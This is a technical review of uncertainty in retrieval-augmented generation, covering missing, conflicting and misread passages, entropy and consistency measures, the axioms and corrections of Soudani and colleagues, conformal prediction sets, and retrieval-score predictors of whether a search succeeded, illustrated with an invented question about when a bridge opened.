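# Evidence uncertainty in retrieval-augmented generation: missing, conflicting and poorly retrieved passages, and when to abstain

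## How a retrieval-augmented system answers, and where doubt enters

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by first searching for passages of text, then having a language model write an answer from them. Without the search, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters. That knowledge stops at some date and leaves out private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term, and RAG has since become the usual way to connect a model to documents it wasn't trained on.

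The search also creates new ways for an answer to go wrong. In an invented example that helps tell them apart, someone asks what year a bridge opened, and the search returns five passages.

### From question to answer

Before the system takes questions, its builders cut their documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When the question about the bridge arrives, the search gives passages a retrieval score, which determines their rank. Keyword search bases the score on the words that the question and passage share. Dense search uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the inner product of the two vectors as the score, so a passage about the bridge's "inauguration" can match a question about its "opening". Many systems run both, because keyword search handles rare names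 well but paraphrase badly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination a robust default.

The system keeps the best few passages, sometimes after a second model has reordered them, and pastes them into a prompt with the question. The language model then writes its answer.

The 2020 system combined its passages differently. Its generator worked out how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and then took a weighted sum:

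p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the top-ranked passages, and the first factor comes from the retrieval score, so a weak match had little influence on the answer. The default now, according to Tang and colleagues, is to put all the passages into one prompt. This keeps their text but drops their scores unless a designer adds them. Without the scores, the model treats a barely relevant passage and an excellent one as the same kind of input.

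In many newer systems the model also runs the search. It chooses whether to search at all, writes the queries and stops when it has enough evidence. The steps stay the same, but the model can repeat them, and the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance.

### Four sources of doubt

The search may have missed the right document, most often when a question needs several facts at once. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran a dense search over 609 news articles with questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. The system can also drop a passage after finding it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*,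 describe a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the passages giving both sentences, but the reordering step pushed one passage below the cut-off, and the model named the wrong defendant.

The passages may also lack the answer. The collection may not contain it, or the search may have found the right document, but the document was split in the wrong place. In another of Leung and colleagues' cases, the retrieved text referred to "this user-friendly platform", but the sentence that identified the platform was just outside the passage. Models do not always detect such gaps. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system replied that the company had raised nothing, although the passages did not mention fundraising.

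The retrieved passages may contradict one another. Better search does not remove this problem because, as *EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out, passages can all be relevant and still support incompatible answers. Error taxonomies tend to omit this problem. Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of error but exclude faults in the document collection, so they have no separate category for contradictory documents.

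Finally, the model may misread the evidence it has. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about charts, tables and complex page layouts in real PDFs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 81.7% accuracy (with half credit for partly correct answers) when given only the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. It reached 74.9% when given three pages chosen by a search inside the same PDF. On these documents, then, the best model lost more accuracy to imperfect reading than to imperfect search, though the search was easy because it was limited to the correct PDF. A similar pattern appears with plain text. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), 2,758 of a system's 6,000 answers failed to match the reference answer, and in 1,510 of those cases the system had read every paragraph labelled as necessary. Some of those 1,510 answers were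 probably correct but worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match.

Misreading includes refusing to answer when the passage contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures in which the supplied passage contained the answer. In most of them, the model's output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, but refusals made up 24% of the failures at 7 billion parameters, the largest model size in the analysis.

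A score based only on final answers cannot distinguish these cases. Tang and colleagues note that it combines failures where the model ignored the evidence with failures where the search never found it. Diagnostic tools therefore work backwards from each wrong answer. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs a fixed sequence of checks and assigns one primary cause. It attributes the error to ranking if fewer than 70% of the labelled evidence sentences appear among the candidates. The threshold is below 100% because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence. Leung and colleagues allow several causes for one error, which seems closer to the truth, since an early error often produces a later one. Both methods require someone to label the correct evidence beforehand, whereas a deployed system has only the passages and their scores.

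### Five passages about a bridge

What one passage has to say about a question is its verdict: it supports an answer, contradicts it, or is silent. The fraction of passages that are not silent is the answering share. The five passages about the bridge could come back in any of these states:

| Situation | What the five passages give | Answering share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five are silent | 0 |
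| 2 | One gives 1932, four are silent | 0.2 |
| 3 | Four give 1932, one is silent | 0.8 |
| 4 | Three give 1932, two give 1937 | 1.0 |

In situation 1, a careful reader would search again with different wording and, if that failed, report that the passages do not give the year. The reader would not conclude that the year is unknown, because the five passages do not show whether the search missed the right document or no such document exists. A reader who remembered a year could offer it, while saying that it came from memory and not from the passages.

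In situation 2, the reader would check whether the one passage that answers is about this bridge or another of the same name, and whether it gives the year of opening or the year construction began. The other four passages don't answer the question, so they aren't evidence against 1932. If the one passage passes both checks, 1932 is a reasonable answer with the single source named, and a second search is worthwhile if much depends on the year.

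Situation 3 is the easy one, and the reader would answer 1932. Some doubt remains because the four passages may all have copied the same source.

In situation 4 the reader would consider why the passages disagree rather than simply count three against two. The passages might differ in age, authority or what they mean by "opened". For example, trains could have crossed from 1932 and cars from 1937. If the passages explain the difference, the reader gives that explanation. Otherwise it reports both years and the sources for each.

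A single number loses most of this information. The fraction of all five passages that give 1932 is 0.2 in situation 2 and 0.6 in situation 4, so 1932 looks three times as well supported where it is contested as where it is not. A system needs at least two quantities: the answering share, and the dispersion, which is how widely the remaining verdicts are spread over different answers.

### Why the model's confidence is a different thing

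Model uncertainty is doubt measured from the model's output: the probabilities it gives to the tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or its stated confidence. Evidence uncertainty comes from the search or the content of the passages, regardless of the model's confidence. It includes missed documents, passages that lack the answer, and passages that contradict each other. A misreading happens inside the model, so the model's output is at least the natural place to look for signs of it.

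In situation 1, a model that learned the year 1932 in training may give it with high confidence even though no passage supports it, and the answer may be right. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. A user could not verify those answers from the passages.

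Keeping the sources of doubt apart matters because they call for different remedies. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, illustrate this with football coaches. Training data may barely mention the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so a system should search. It mentions Chelsea's coach often but gives several names, because the club has changed coach so many times, so the system should reason about which name is the most recent. This example concerns what a model learned in training, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. Situation 1 calls for another search and situation 4 for a comparison of the sources. A single confidence score could be low in both situations and would not show which remedy to try. Shin, Cha and Lee (2026), in *ERA*, also find this limitation in methods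 that rely on a single score.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness or ambiguity, which no information can reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin toss, where no amount of extra data will improve on a forecast of 50%.

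Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula. Let x be the input, y the answer, θ the parameters of a model and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Averaging over all the models that fit the training data gives:

H(average of p(y | x, θ)) = average of H(p(y | x, θ)) + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each model's own predictions, which counts as aleatoric. The last term measures how much the models' predictions differ, which counts as epistemic. Suppose two models fit the data equally well, but one assigns all its probability to 1932 and the other to 1937. Neither model's prediction is uncertain on its own, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

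A deployed system normally has only one language model, though, so there is no disagreement between models to measure and the last term is zero. As Lin and colleagues observe, all the doubt then counts as aleatoric, even where it reflects missing knowledge. If a single model reads the passages in situation 4 and assigns 60% probability to 1932 and 40% to 1937, its doubt counts as irreducible under the formula, even though the town archive might quickly settle the date.

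Researchers also disagree about whether conflict is epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *EvidentialRAG* treats contradictions among sources as epistemic, while *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists conflicting annotations as aleatoric. Each label suits some conflicts. If 1937 is a misprint, one better source removes the conflict. If historians dispute which ceremony counted as the opening, more documents will record the dispute without resolving it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) separate the two by type of question. More evidence about the US corporate tax rate should converge on one figure, while more evidence about what small business owners think of tax policy should converge on a range of views. A system that reduces that range to one answer has made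 an error. But when three passages support one answer and two support another, the system often cannot tell which type of conflict it has.

The labels can also change while the system works. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a gap in knowledge looks epistemic until further searches fail to close it, and then looks aleatoric. The uncertainty in an ambiguous question looks aleatoric at first, but becomes epistemic once someone thinks to ask the user what "opened" means. They cite an older argument from engineering, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that modellers use the two words only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce. That describes a search system rather well, though it may go too far for coin tosses.

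Misreading is the hardest source of doubt to classify. It is epistemic by most definitions, because a better model would reduce it, yet more information can make it worse. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), adding passages to the prompt kept raising the chance that the right one was among them, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

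### The basic measures

Many systems obtain verdicts automatically with natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Here the first text is the passage and the second is a proposed answer, written as a sentence. Fact-checking uses nearly the same three labels. In FEVER, a benchmark on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system, each claim is labelled as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or without enough information there to decide.

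The other terms in the table describe how well a system knows when to answer. All the figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | Classifying whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | "It opened in May 1932" against "It opened in 1937": contradiction 0.96, neutral 0.03, entailment 0.01 |
| Abstention | Declining to give a definite answer | The system declines 20 of 100 questions |
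| Coverage | The fraction of questions that the system answers | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Selective accuracy | Accuracy on the questions that the system chose to answer | 72 of those 80 are right, or 90% |
| AUROC | The probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance | Correct answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.3: the correct one is higher in 5 of 6 pairs, or 0.83 |
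| Calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed over bins of confidence | 60 answers at 0.9 confidence, 45 right (gap 0.15); 40 at 0.6, 24 right (gap 0): 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 |

Selective accuracy means little without coverage, because a system that answers only its easiest question can score 100%. It also doesn't count the correct answers lost by abstaining. Suppose the system in the table would have got 6 of its 20 declined questions right. In that case, abstaining raised its accuracy from 78% to 90% but lost 6 correct answers.

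A system can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration error, or the reverse. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. In the calibration example, 69 of 100 answers are right, so a system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.69 would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Lin and colleagues note that such constant predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't help in deciding which answers to trust. They also warn that calibration error depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and that changing the bins can change which method scores best.

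## Why the model's own confidence misses problems in the evidence

Researchers designed most measures of model uncertainty for prompts that contain only a question. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* that measured uncertainty tends to fall when the prompt also contains retrieved passages, often whether or not the passages help. That finding needs some qualification, but later work on other systems also shows that a model's confidence can fail to match the evidence.

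### Measuring doubt from repeated answers

Suppose a model answers the question about the bridge ten times, choosing its tokens with some randomness. It writes "1932" four times, "It opened in 1932" three times and "1937" three times, and it gives these answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Predictive entropy is the average of −ln p over the ten answers, where p is the probability of each answer:

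(4 × 0.92 + 3 × 1.20 + 3 × 1.20) / 10 ≈ 1.09

A model that always gave the same answer with probability 1 would score 0. But 1.09 overstates the doubt, because two of the three answers differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. The totals here are 0.7 for 1932 and 0.3 for 1937. Soudani and colleagues average −ln p over the groups, which gives (0.36 + 1.20) / 2 = 0.78.

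Both kinds of entropy need token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Similarity-based measures need only the text of the answers. They score how alike each pair is, say 1 for the same meaning and 0 for different meanings. The degree measure is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, which is 0.42 for the bridge. Another measure, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the scores to give a softened count of distinct meanings. With ten answers, it ranges from 1 when all agree to 10 when no two are alike, and it is 2 for the bridge.

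A system can also show the model its own answer and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True", a method called P(true). Or it can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, as *NOVA* (2026) does with passages that range from correct to irrelevant.

*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that semantic entropy, which is calculated from repeated answers, takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as entropy calculated from the tokens of a single answer. It also describes a small classifier that needs less computation because it estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activations. The estimates have a correlation of 0.82 with the real values, and producing them adds less than a millisecond per token.

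None of these measures checks an answer against the passages. All ten answers come from one model and one prompt, so if the search missed the right document, all ten were written without it and may still agree perfectly.

### Five conditions on how uncertainty should change

Soudani and colleagues compare a model's answer without passages to its answer with them, and give axioms for how a sensible uncertainty measure should change in five cases. Their example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, where Old Trafford is the correct answer and Wembley is a wrong one.

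| Axiom | Answer without passages | Answer with passages | The passages | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Trafford | Old Trafford | support Old Trafford | fall |
| 2 | Wembley | Wembley | contradict Wembley | rise |
| 3 | Wembley | Old Trafford | support Old Trafford and contradict Wembley | fall |
| 4 | Old Trafford | Wembley | support Old Trafford and contradict Wembley | rise |
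| 5 | Either | The same | have nothing to do with the question | stay about the same |

They tested seven measures on two models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, sampling ten answers to each question. About 3,000 questions came from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure). The models answered every question without passages and with passages from three search methods: keyword search, dense search, and keyword search followed by reordering. The models also answered with a passage known to be relevant, and with one drawn at random from the collection.

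### What the passages did to the scores

On PopQA, adding a random passage lowered Llama2-chat's average EigV from 4.25 to 2.28. This means that ten answers spread over about two meanings instead of four, although the passage had nothing to do with the question. The relevant passage lowered EigV to 1.17. Mistral's average EigV fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either passage, so agreement among its answers did not, on average, distinguish the relevant passage from the random one.

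The paper's claim that any context lowers uncertainty is too strong. On TriviaQA, a random passage raised Llama2-chat's predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 and its semantic entropy from 4.39 to 4.48, while EigV fell from 2.52 to 2.21.

Another problem with the design is that the prompt with passages demanded an answer of at most ten tokens, while the prompt without passages set no limit. Short answers have less room to vary, so some of the fall may come from the instruction. There is weak evidence for this in the questions where a random passage left Llama2-chat's answer unchanged. For those questions, EigV barely moved on PopQA (2.27 to 2.22) and rose slightly on the other two question sets. The large average fall must therefore come from questions where the answer changed, and the study's exact-match rule counts even a difference in wording as a change. Using the same ten-token limit in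 both prompts would show how much of the fall the limit caused.

Uncertainty mostly fell when the model ended up with a right answer, as axioms 1 and 3 require. It also fell when the model ended up with a wrong answer, although axioms 2 and 4 require it to rise. On PopQA with keyword search, Llama2-chat's EigV dropped from 2.45 to 1.34 when the model kept a wrong answer, and from 2.59 to 1.45 when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. With dense search, EigV rose on only 7% of the PopQA questions where the model kept a wrong answer.

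With the passages in the prompt, wrong answers still had a slightly higher average EigV (1.34 and 1.45) than right ones (1.17 and 1.14), but with dense search EigV reached an AUROC of only 0.62 on PopQA. Adding passages to the prompt lowered AUROC for most uncertainty measures, except when the passage was the relevant one.

All seven measures satisfied Axiom 5 for Mistral on PopQA, but not on the other question sets. With Llama2-chat, the violations were small rises in uncertainty when a random passage left the answer unchanged. These errors seem fairly harmless, since they make the system more cautious.

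### Rescaling uncertainty by support

Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction, which multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on how well the passages support the answer:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − α) × uncertainty

α = 0.05 × (answer unchanged) + 0.05 × (support for the old answer) + 0.90 × (support for the new answer)

Each bracket holds a score between 0 and 1. An NLI model scores whether the answer is unchanged. For support, the best results came from MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a text backs up a sentence. If the model keeps its answer and the passages fully support it, α is 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If it keeps an answer that the passages don't support at all, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%.

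The table gives the AUROC before and after the correction, with MiniCheck and dense search.

| Model and measure | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| Llama2-chat, EigV | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.70 |
| Mistral, EigV | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.70 |

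These gains are useful, though they are smaller for Mistral and there is one slight loss. It is less clear that they validate the axioms, as the paper argues they do because AUROC rose as more questions satisfied the axioms. The weights came from a search for values that improved both at once, so it isn't surprising that both improved. In one case, Llama2-chat's semantic entropy on Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 even though the share of questions satisfying axiom 2 fell from 34% to 33%.

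A simpler reading is that nearly all the weight is on whether the passages support the final answer, which is informative regardless of the axioms. Testing the support score on its own would show how much the model's uncertainty contributes to the result.

### What the axioms leave out

The paper calls all five axioms "theorems" but gives proofs only for axioms 3 and 4. Both proofs rest on a lemma that a false answer always has higher uncertainty than a true one. This holds only for a perfect measure, one with an AUROC of 1, so the proofs give no independent reason to accept the two axioms. The axioms are still useful for showing that the measures fail mainly when passages are present and the answer is false.

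The framework also assumes that the passages are true and do not contradict one another. If three passages give 1932 and two give 1937, no axiom applies, so measuring how confident models are when they read contradictory documents requires separate tests. Another gap, stated in the paper, is that the axioms don't cover a model that switches from one answer to another when the passages contradict both.

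Even axiom 1 is questionable. If a model learned a fact from Wikipedia and the search returns the same Wikipedia page, the passage is hardly new evidence, so it isn't obvious that the model should become more certain.

The study's main test of the axioms compared answers with the known correct answer and did not examine the passages. It therefore treated a wrong answer as contradicted even if the retrieved passages did not address the question, which would give no reason for uncertainty to rise. The results with the relevant passage partly meet this objection, because that passage should contain the right answer. On Natural Questions, Llama2-chat's EigV still fell from 2.34 to 1.22 when the model kept a wrong answer with that passage in the prompt.

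Axioms 2 and 4 failed again in a further test, which used an NLI model to compare the answers with the passages. But the test counted "neutral" as support, so it didn't separate passages that support an answer from passages that don't address it, which a system must do to notice missing evidence.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its answer. If a passage makes the model more confident in a wrong answer, a low entropy score correctly describes that confidence, but it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence.

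### Tests on newer models

Llama2-chat and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and newer models might respond to passages more sensibly. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tests the easiest case, axiom 1, with Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-80B. It compares the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with and without relevant documents, using only questions that the model answers correctly both ways. The shift was significant for all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps), but only for Llama4 on PopQA. On Natural Questions it wasn't significant for any model, and for two of them the difference had the opposite sign. So token probabilities don't respond consistently even when the documents are relevant and the answer is right.

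*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p per token. Perplexity was very good at separating correct answers from versions with a planted factual error, even after controlling for length. But when the experiment changed what the search retrieved, the same score no longer meant the same thing. The paper concludes that perplexity signals risk only when the passages make unsupported content less probable. This fits the bridge example, where a passage that gives 1932 should make the answer "1937" improbable. If no passage gives the year, nothing in the evidence lowers the probability of a misremembered 1937.

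This also affects attempts to measure how much a model uses its passages. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) compares entropy before and after the passages are added and treats the reduction as information gained, with an allowance for noisy passages that raise entropy. The PopQA results suggest caution with any such score, because a random passage can lower the model's uncertainty without giving it any information.

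### Repeating the search as well as the answer

If ten answers from the same passages can't reveal a failed search, an obvious remedy is to vary the search too. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, do this for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. Their method, R2C, first lets the system answer normally. It then reruns the process several times, disturbing a single step in each run with one of three randomly chosen changes:

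- It rewords the search query and leaves the reasoning before it alone.
- It has the model treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and write a new query in response.
- It summarises the retrieved documents after the final answer and has the model check whether they support the answer and whether the answer fits the question. If the check fails, the system starts searching again.

The confidence is the share of reruns that reach the original answer. If eight out of ten do, it is 0.8.

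R2C was tested on five such systems with Qwen-2.5-7B as the model, using 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and Musique. Questions in the last two need facts from several documents. R2C had the highest average AUROC at 0.82, followed by P(true) at 0.77, EigV at 0.68 and semantic entropy at 0.58. Predictive entropy scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. R2C also did best on average with Gemma2-9b (0.81) and GPT-4o-mini (0.83).

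A comparison within the same experiment supports the idea that the search itself needs to vary. One rival method, which keeps all the retrieved documents and regenerates only what follows the last search, used about 6 different documents per question and reached an AUROC of 0.71. Two others, which rerun all or part of the process, including searches, used 15 to 16 documents and reached 0.74 and 0.77. R2C used about 25. However, the method that keeps its documents beat R2C on Musique with one of the five systems, and the methods also differ in other ways.

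Reruns take a lot of compute, but R2C needed only three to match the results that the closest competing methods got with ten. It generated about 700 tokens, compared with about 1,700 for the other methods.

The R2C score can also be used to decide when to abstain, without training the model to refuse. R2C made the right choice between answering and declining on 80% of questions, against 75% for the next-best method. But the systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, so declining every question would have been the right choice about 72% of the time. On Musique, the hardest set, R2C did no better on average than a system that always declines.

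Like other single scores, R2C doesn't show whether the doubt comes from contradictory documents or from a missing answer, because it measures total uncertainty and isn't meant to separate the sources. And if every version of the query leads to the same mistaken page, the reruns will agree.

### How retrieval changes the number of plausible options

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of varied wording by turning eight datasets, ranging from health claims to code, into multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read the probability the model gives to every option, then use conformal prediction to keep a set of options that should contain the right one for 90% of questions. A larger set means greater uncertainty.

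One of their two methods for building the set starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. For each question, it records 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right option. It then finds the value that 1 − p does not exceed for 90% of the questions. If that value is 0.8, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first two.

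This makes set size partly a measure of accuracy. A system that often gives the right option a low probability needs a looser cut-off to reach 90%, which also enlarges its sets on easy questions. Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size across RAG methods, but some of that correlation comes from how the sets are built.

Retrieval often improved both accuracy and set size. With Llama-3.1-8B on DialFact, a dataset of claims made in conversation, plain RAG raised accuracy from 47% to 72% and reduced the average set size from 2.55 options to 2.05. On the health claims in HealthVer, accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, but the average set size barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.65.

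Irrelevant documents made the sets larger, which looks like the opposite of what happened to EigV on PopQA. Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones. On a task of matching messages to code changes, accuracy fell from 76% to 22% and the average set grew from 2.46 to 4.47 options. On DialFact, accuracy fell from 72% to 47% and the average set grew from 2.05 to 2.36. Little changed on ODEX, a coding task that the model does well without documents.

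The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The sets still contained the right option about 90% of the time, which required larger sets when accuracy was only 22%. EigV is not tied to accuracy in this way. The 90% guarantee also assumes that new questions and documents resemble those used for calibration. If a deployed system's search suddenly got worse, its cut-off would stay the same and the guarantee would no longer hold.

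In other tests, changes in set size did not match changes in accuracy. HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer written by the model, fell from 40% to 24% accuracy on olympiad mathematics when the number of documents rose from 10 to 500, but its sets grew only from 3.69 to 3.83 options. On the general-knowledge questions of CRAG, showing the model its own earlier confidence barely changed the accuracy of plain RAG (68% and 67%) but enlarged the sets from 2.29 to 2.91 options. Showing it a false version, with the top confidence swapped onto another option, lowered accuracy to 61%. The documents were the same in all three conditions.

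How a system combines passages also affects its uncertainty. REPLUG runs the model once per passage and averages the predictions, weighted by retrieval score, much as the 2020 system did. On CRAG it was about as accurate as plain RAG (67% against 68%), but its sets averaged 3.72 options, compared with 2.29 for plain RAG. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the larger sets to disagreement among the passages. Passages that don't contain the answer could also enlarge the sets, because the model has to guess when it reads one alone, and that guess is included in the average.

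The clearest failure comes from HealthVer, where each question has three options. Nguyen and colleagues split the questions by whether the model had answered them correctly without documents. With plain RAG, the model correctly answered 88% of the questions it had previously got right, but only 27% of those it had got wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The average set sizes for the two groups were similar, at 2.59 and 2.69 respectively.

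## What retrieval scores reveal about whether the search succeeded

Retrieval scores are a weak signal of whether a search failed, and they don't indicate whether the retrieved passages agree. How the scores compare with one another is more informative than how high they are. The scores are available before the model writes anything and take almost no compute to read. If they were more reliable, a system could use them to decide when to search again or decline without generating an answer.

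### What the score measures

A retrieval score measures how well a passage matches a question. It doesn't show whether the passage is true or meets every condition in the question. If the question asks what year a bridge opened, a passage about another bridge with the same name, or about the year the right bridge closed for repairs, can score nearly as high as the passage that gives the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers favoured short passages, early mentions and literal word matches over passages that contained the answer.

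Builders still often treat the score as a measure of confidence. LangChain, a toolkit for building RAG systems, has a built-in option that keeps only passages above a fixed score, and the reference page for *as_retriever* uses 0.8 in its example. A threshold takes one line of code, needs no labelled data and lets the system return nothing when nothing matches, but it works only if 0.8 means the same thing for every question. Keyword search scores vary with the length of the question, so researchers seldom use the top score without normalising it, according to *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction* (2023). Dense scores usually stay within a fixed range, but that doesn't make them comparable between questions.

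### Two lists with the same top score

Suppose two searches each return five passages, with these scores:

- List A: 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58
- List B: 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83

A threshold of 0.8 keeps one passage from list A and all five from list B, so list B looks better, but measures of spread rank list A higher.

| Measure | Calculation | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | The highest score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
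| Score gap | The highest score minus the lowest in the list | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | The root of the average squared distance from the mean | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Normalised query commitment (NQC) | The standard deviation divided by the mean score | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| Top score × standard deviation | The product of the two | 0.087 | 0.006 |

For list A, the mean is 0.648 and the squared distances from it add up to 0.0519. Dividing by five gives 0.0104, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.10. All four measures of spread rest on the idea that a passage that answers the question should score clearly higher than the others. One passage does in list A, but in list B the top passage scores barely higher than the fifth.

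The table uses a version of NQC that Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) adapted for dense search in *The Magnitude Mirage*. The original NQC has a different divisor, the score that the whole collection would get if it were one document.

### Query performance prediction

Information retrieval researchers have long tried to estimate how well a search went without anyone judging the results, a task they call query performance prediction. An early method, by Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, compares the words in the retrieved documents with the words in the whole collection:

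clarity = Σ p(word | query) × log₂ [p(word | query) / p(word | collection)]

A query's clarity score measures how much the word frequencies in its best-matching documents differ from those in the whole collection. A request about the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, because words such as "bank" and "rate" were far more common in its best-matching documents than in the collection. The vague question "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37 bits. Across several test collections, clarity had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.58 with the quality of the results.

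Clarity fails when the results are coherent but about the wrong thing. One query was about the telephone company MCI, but the name had been wrongly expanded to "Multiport Communications Interface". The query had high clarity and an average precision of zero. Score-based measures share this weakness, since the score of a passage about the wrong bridge can stand out as much as the score of one about the right bridge.

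Later methods used only the scores, not the words. Pérez-Iglesias and Araujo (2009), in *Ranking List Dispersion as a Query Performance Predictor*, found that the standard deviation of the scores correlated with the quality of the ranking. Shtok, Kurland and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*, argued that a low standard deviation indicates query drift, the presence of off-topic material in the results. Their argument applies to methods that match the wording of the text, such as keyword search.

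*The Fusion Tax* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the classical predictors work less well on neural rankers. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors on four collections with both older and neural search methods. Some predictors worked moderately well on two of the collections but not on the other two. Using them to choose search settings for each query brought only marginal gains.

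### How well the measures predict a successful search

Holdcroft and colleagues tested the measures on 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. Four datasets come from BEIR, where matching the meaning of the question is usually enough. Twelve come from TEMPO, whose questions include conditions about time, and twelve from BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that would solve a given problem. A search counted as successful if its results included at least one relevant document. AUROC here shows how well a measure separates successful searches from failed ones.

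The table gives the average AUROC over the 11 retrievers, using the 25 top-ranked documents.

| Measure | BEIR | TEMPO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Score gap | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| NQC | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Top score × standard deviation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On BRIGHT, the top score had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61 for every retriever. Holdcroft and colleagues explain that dense retrievers are trained to score documents by closeness of meaning, so documents on the right subject score highly even when they fail a condition in the question. The spread measures do better than the top score, and on average they perform about equally well. The largest gain was for the retriever Instructor-Large on BEIR, where AUROC rose from 0.58 with the top score to 0.74 with the top score multiplied by the standard deviation.

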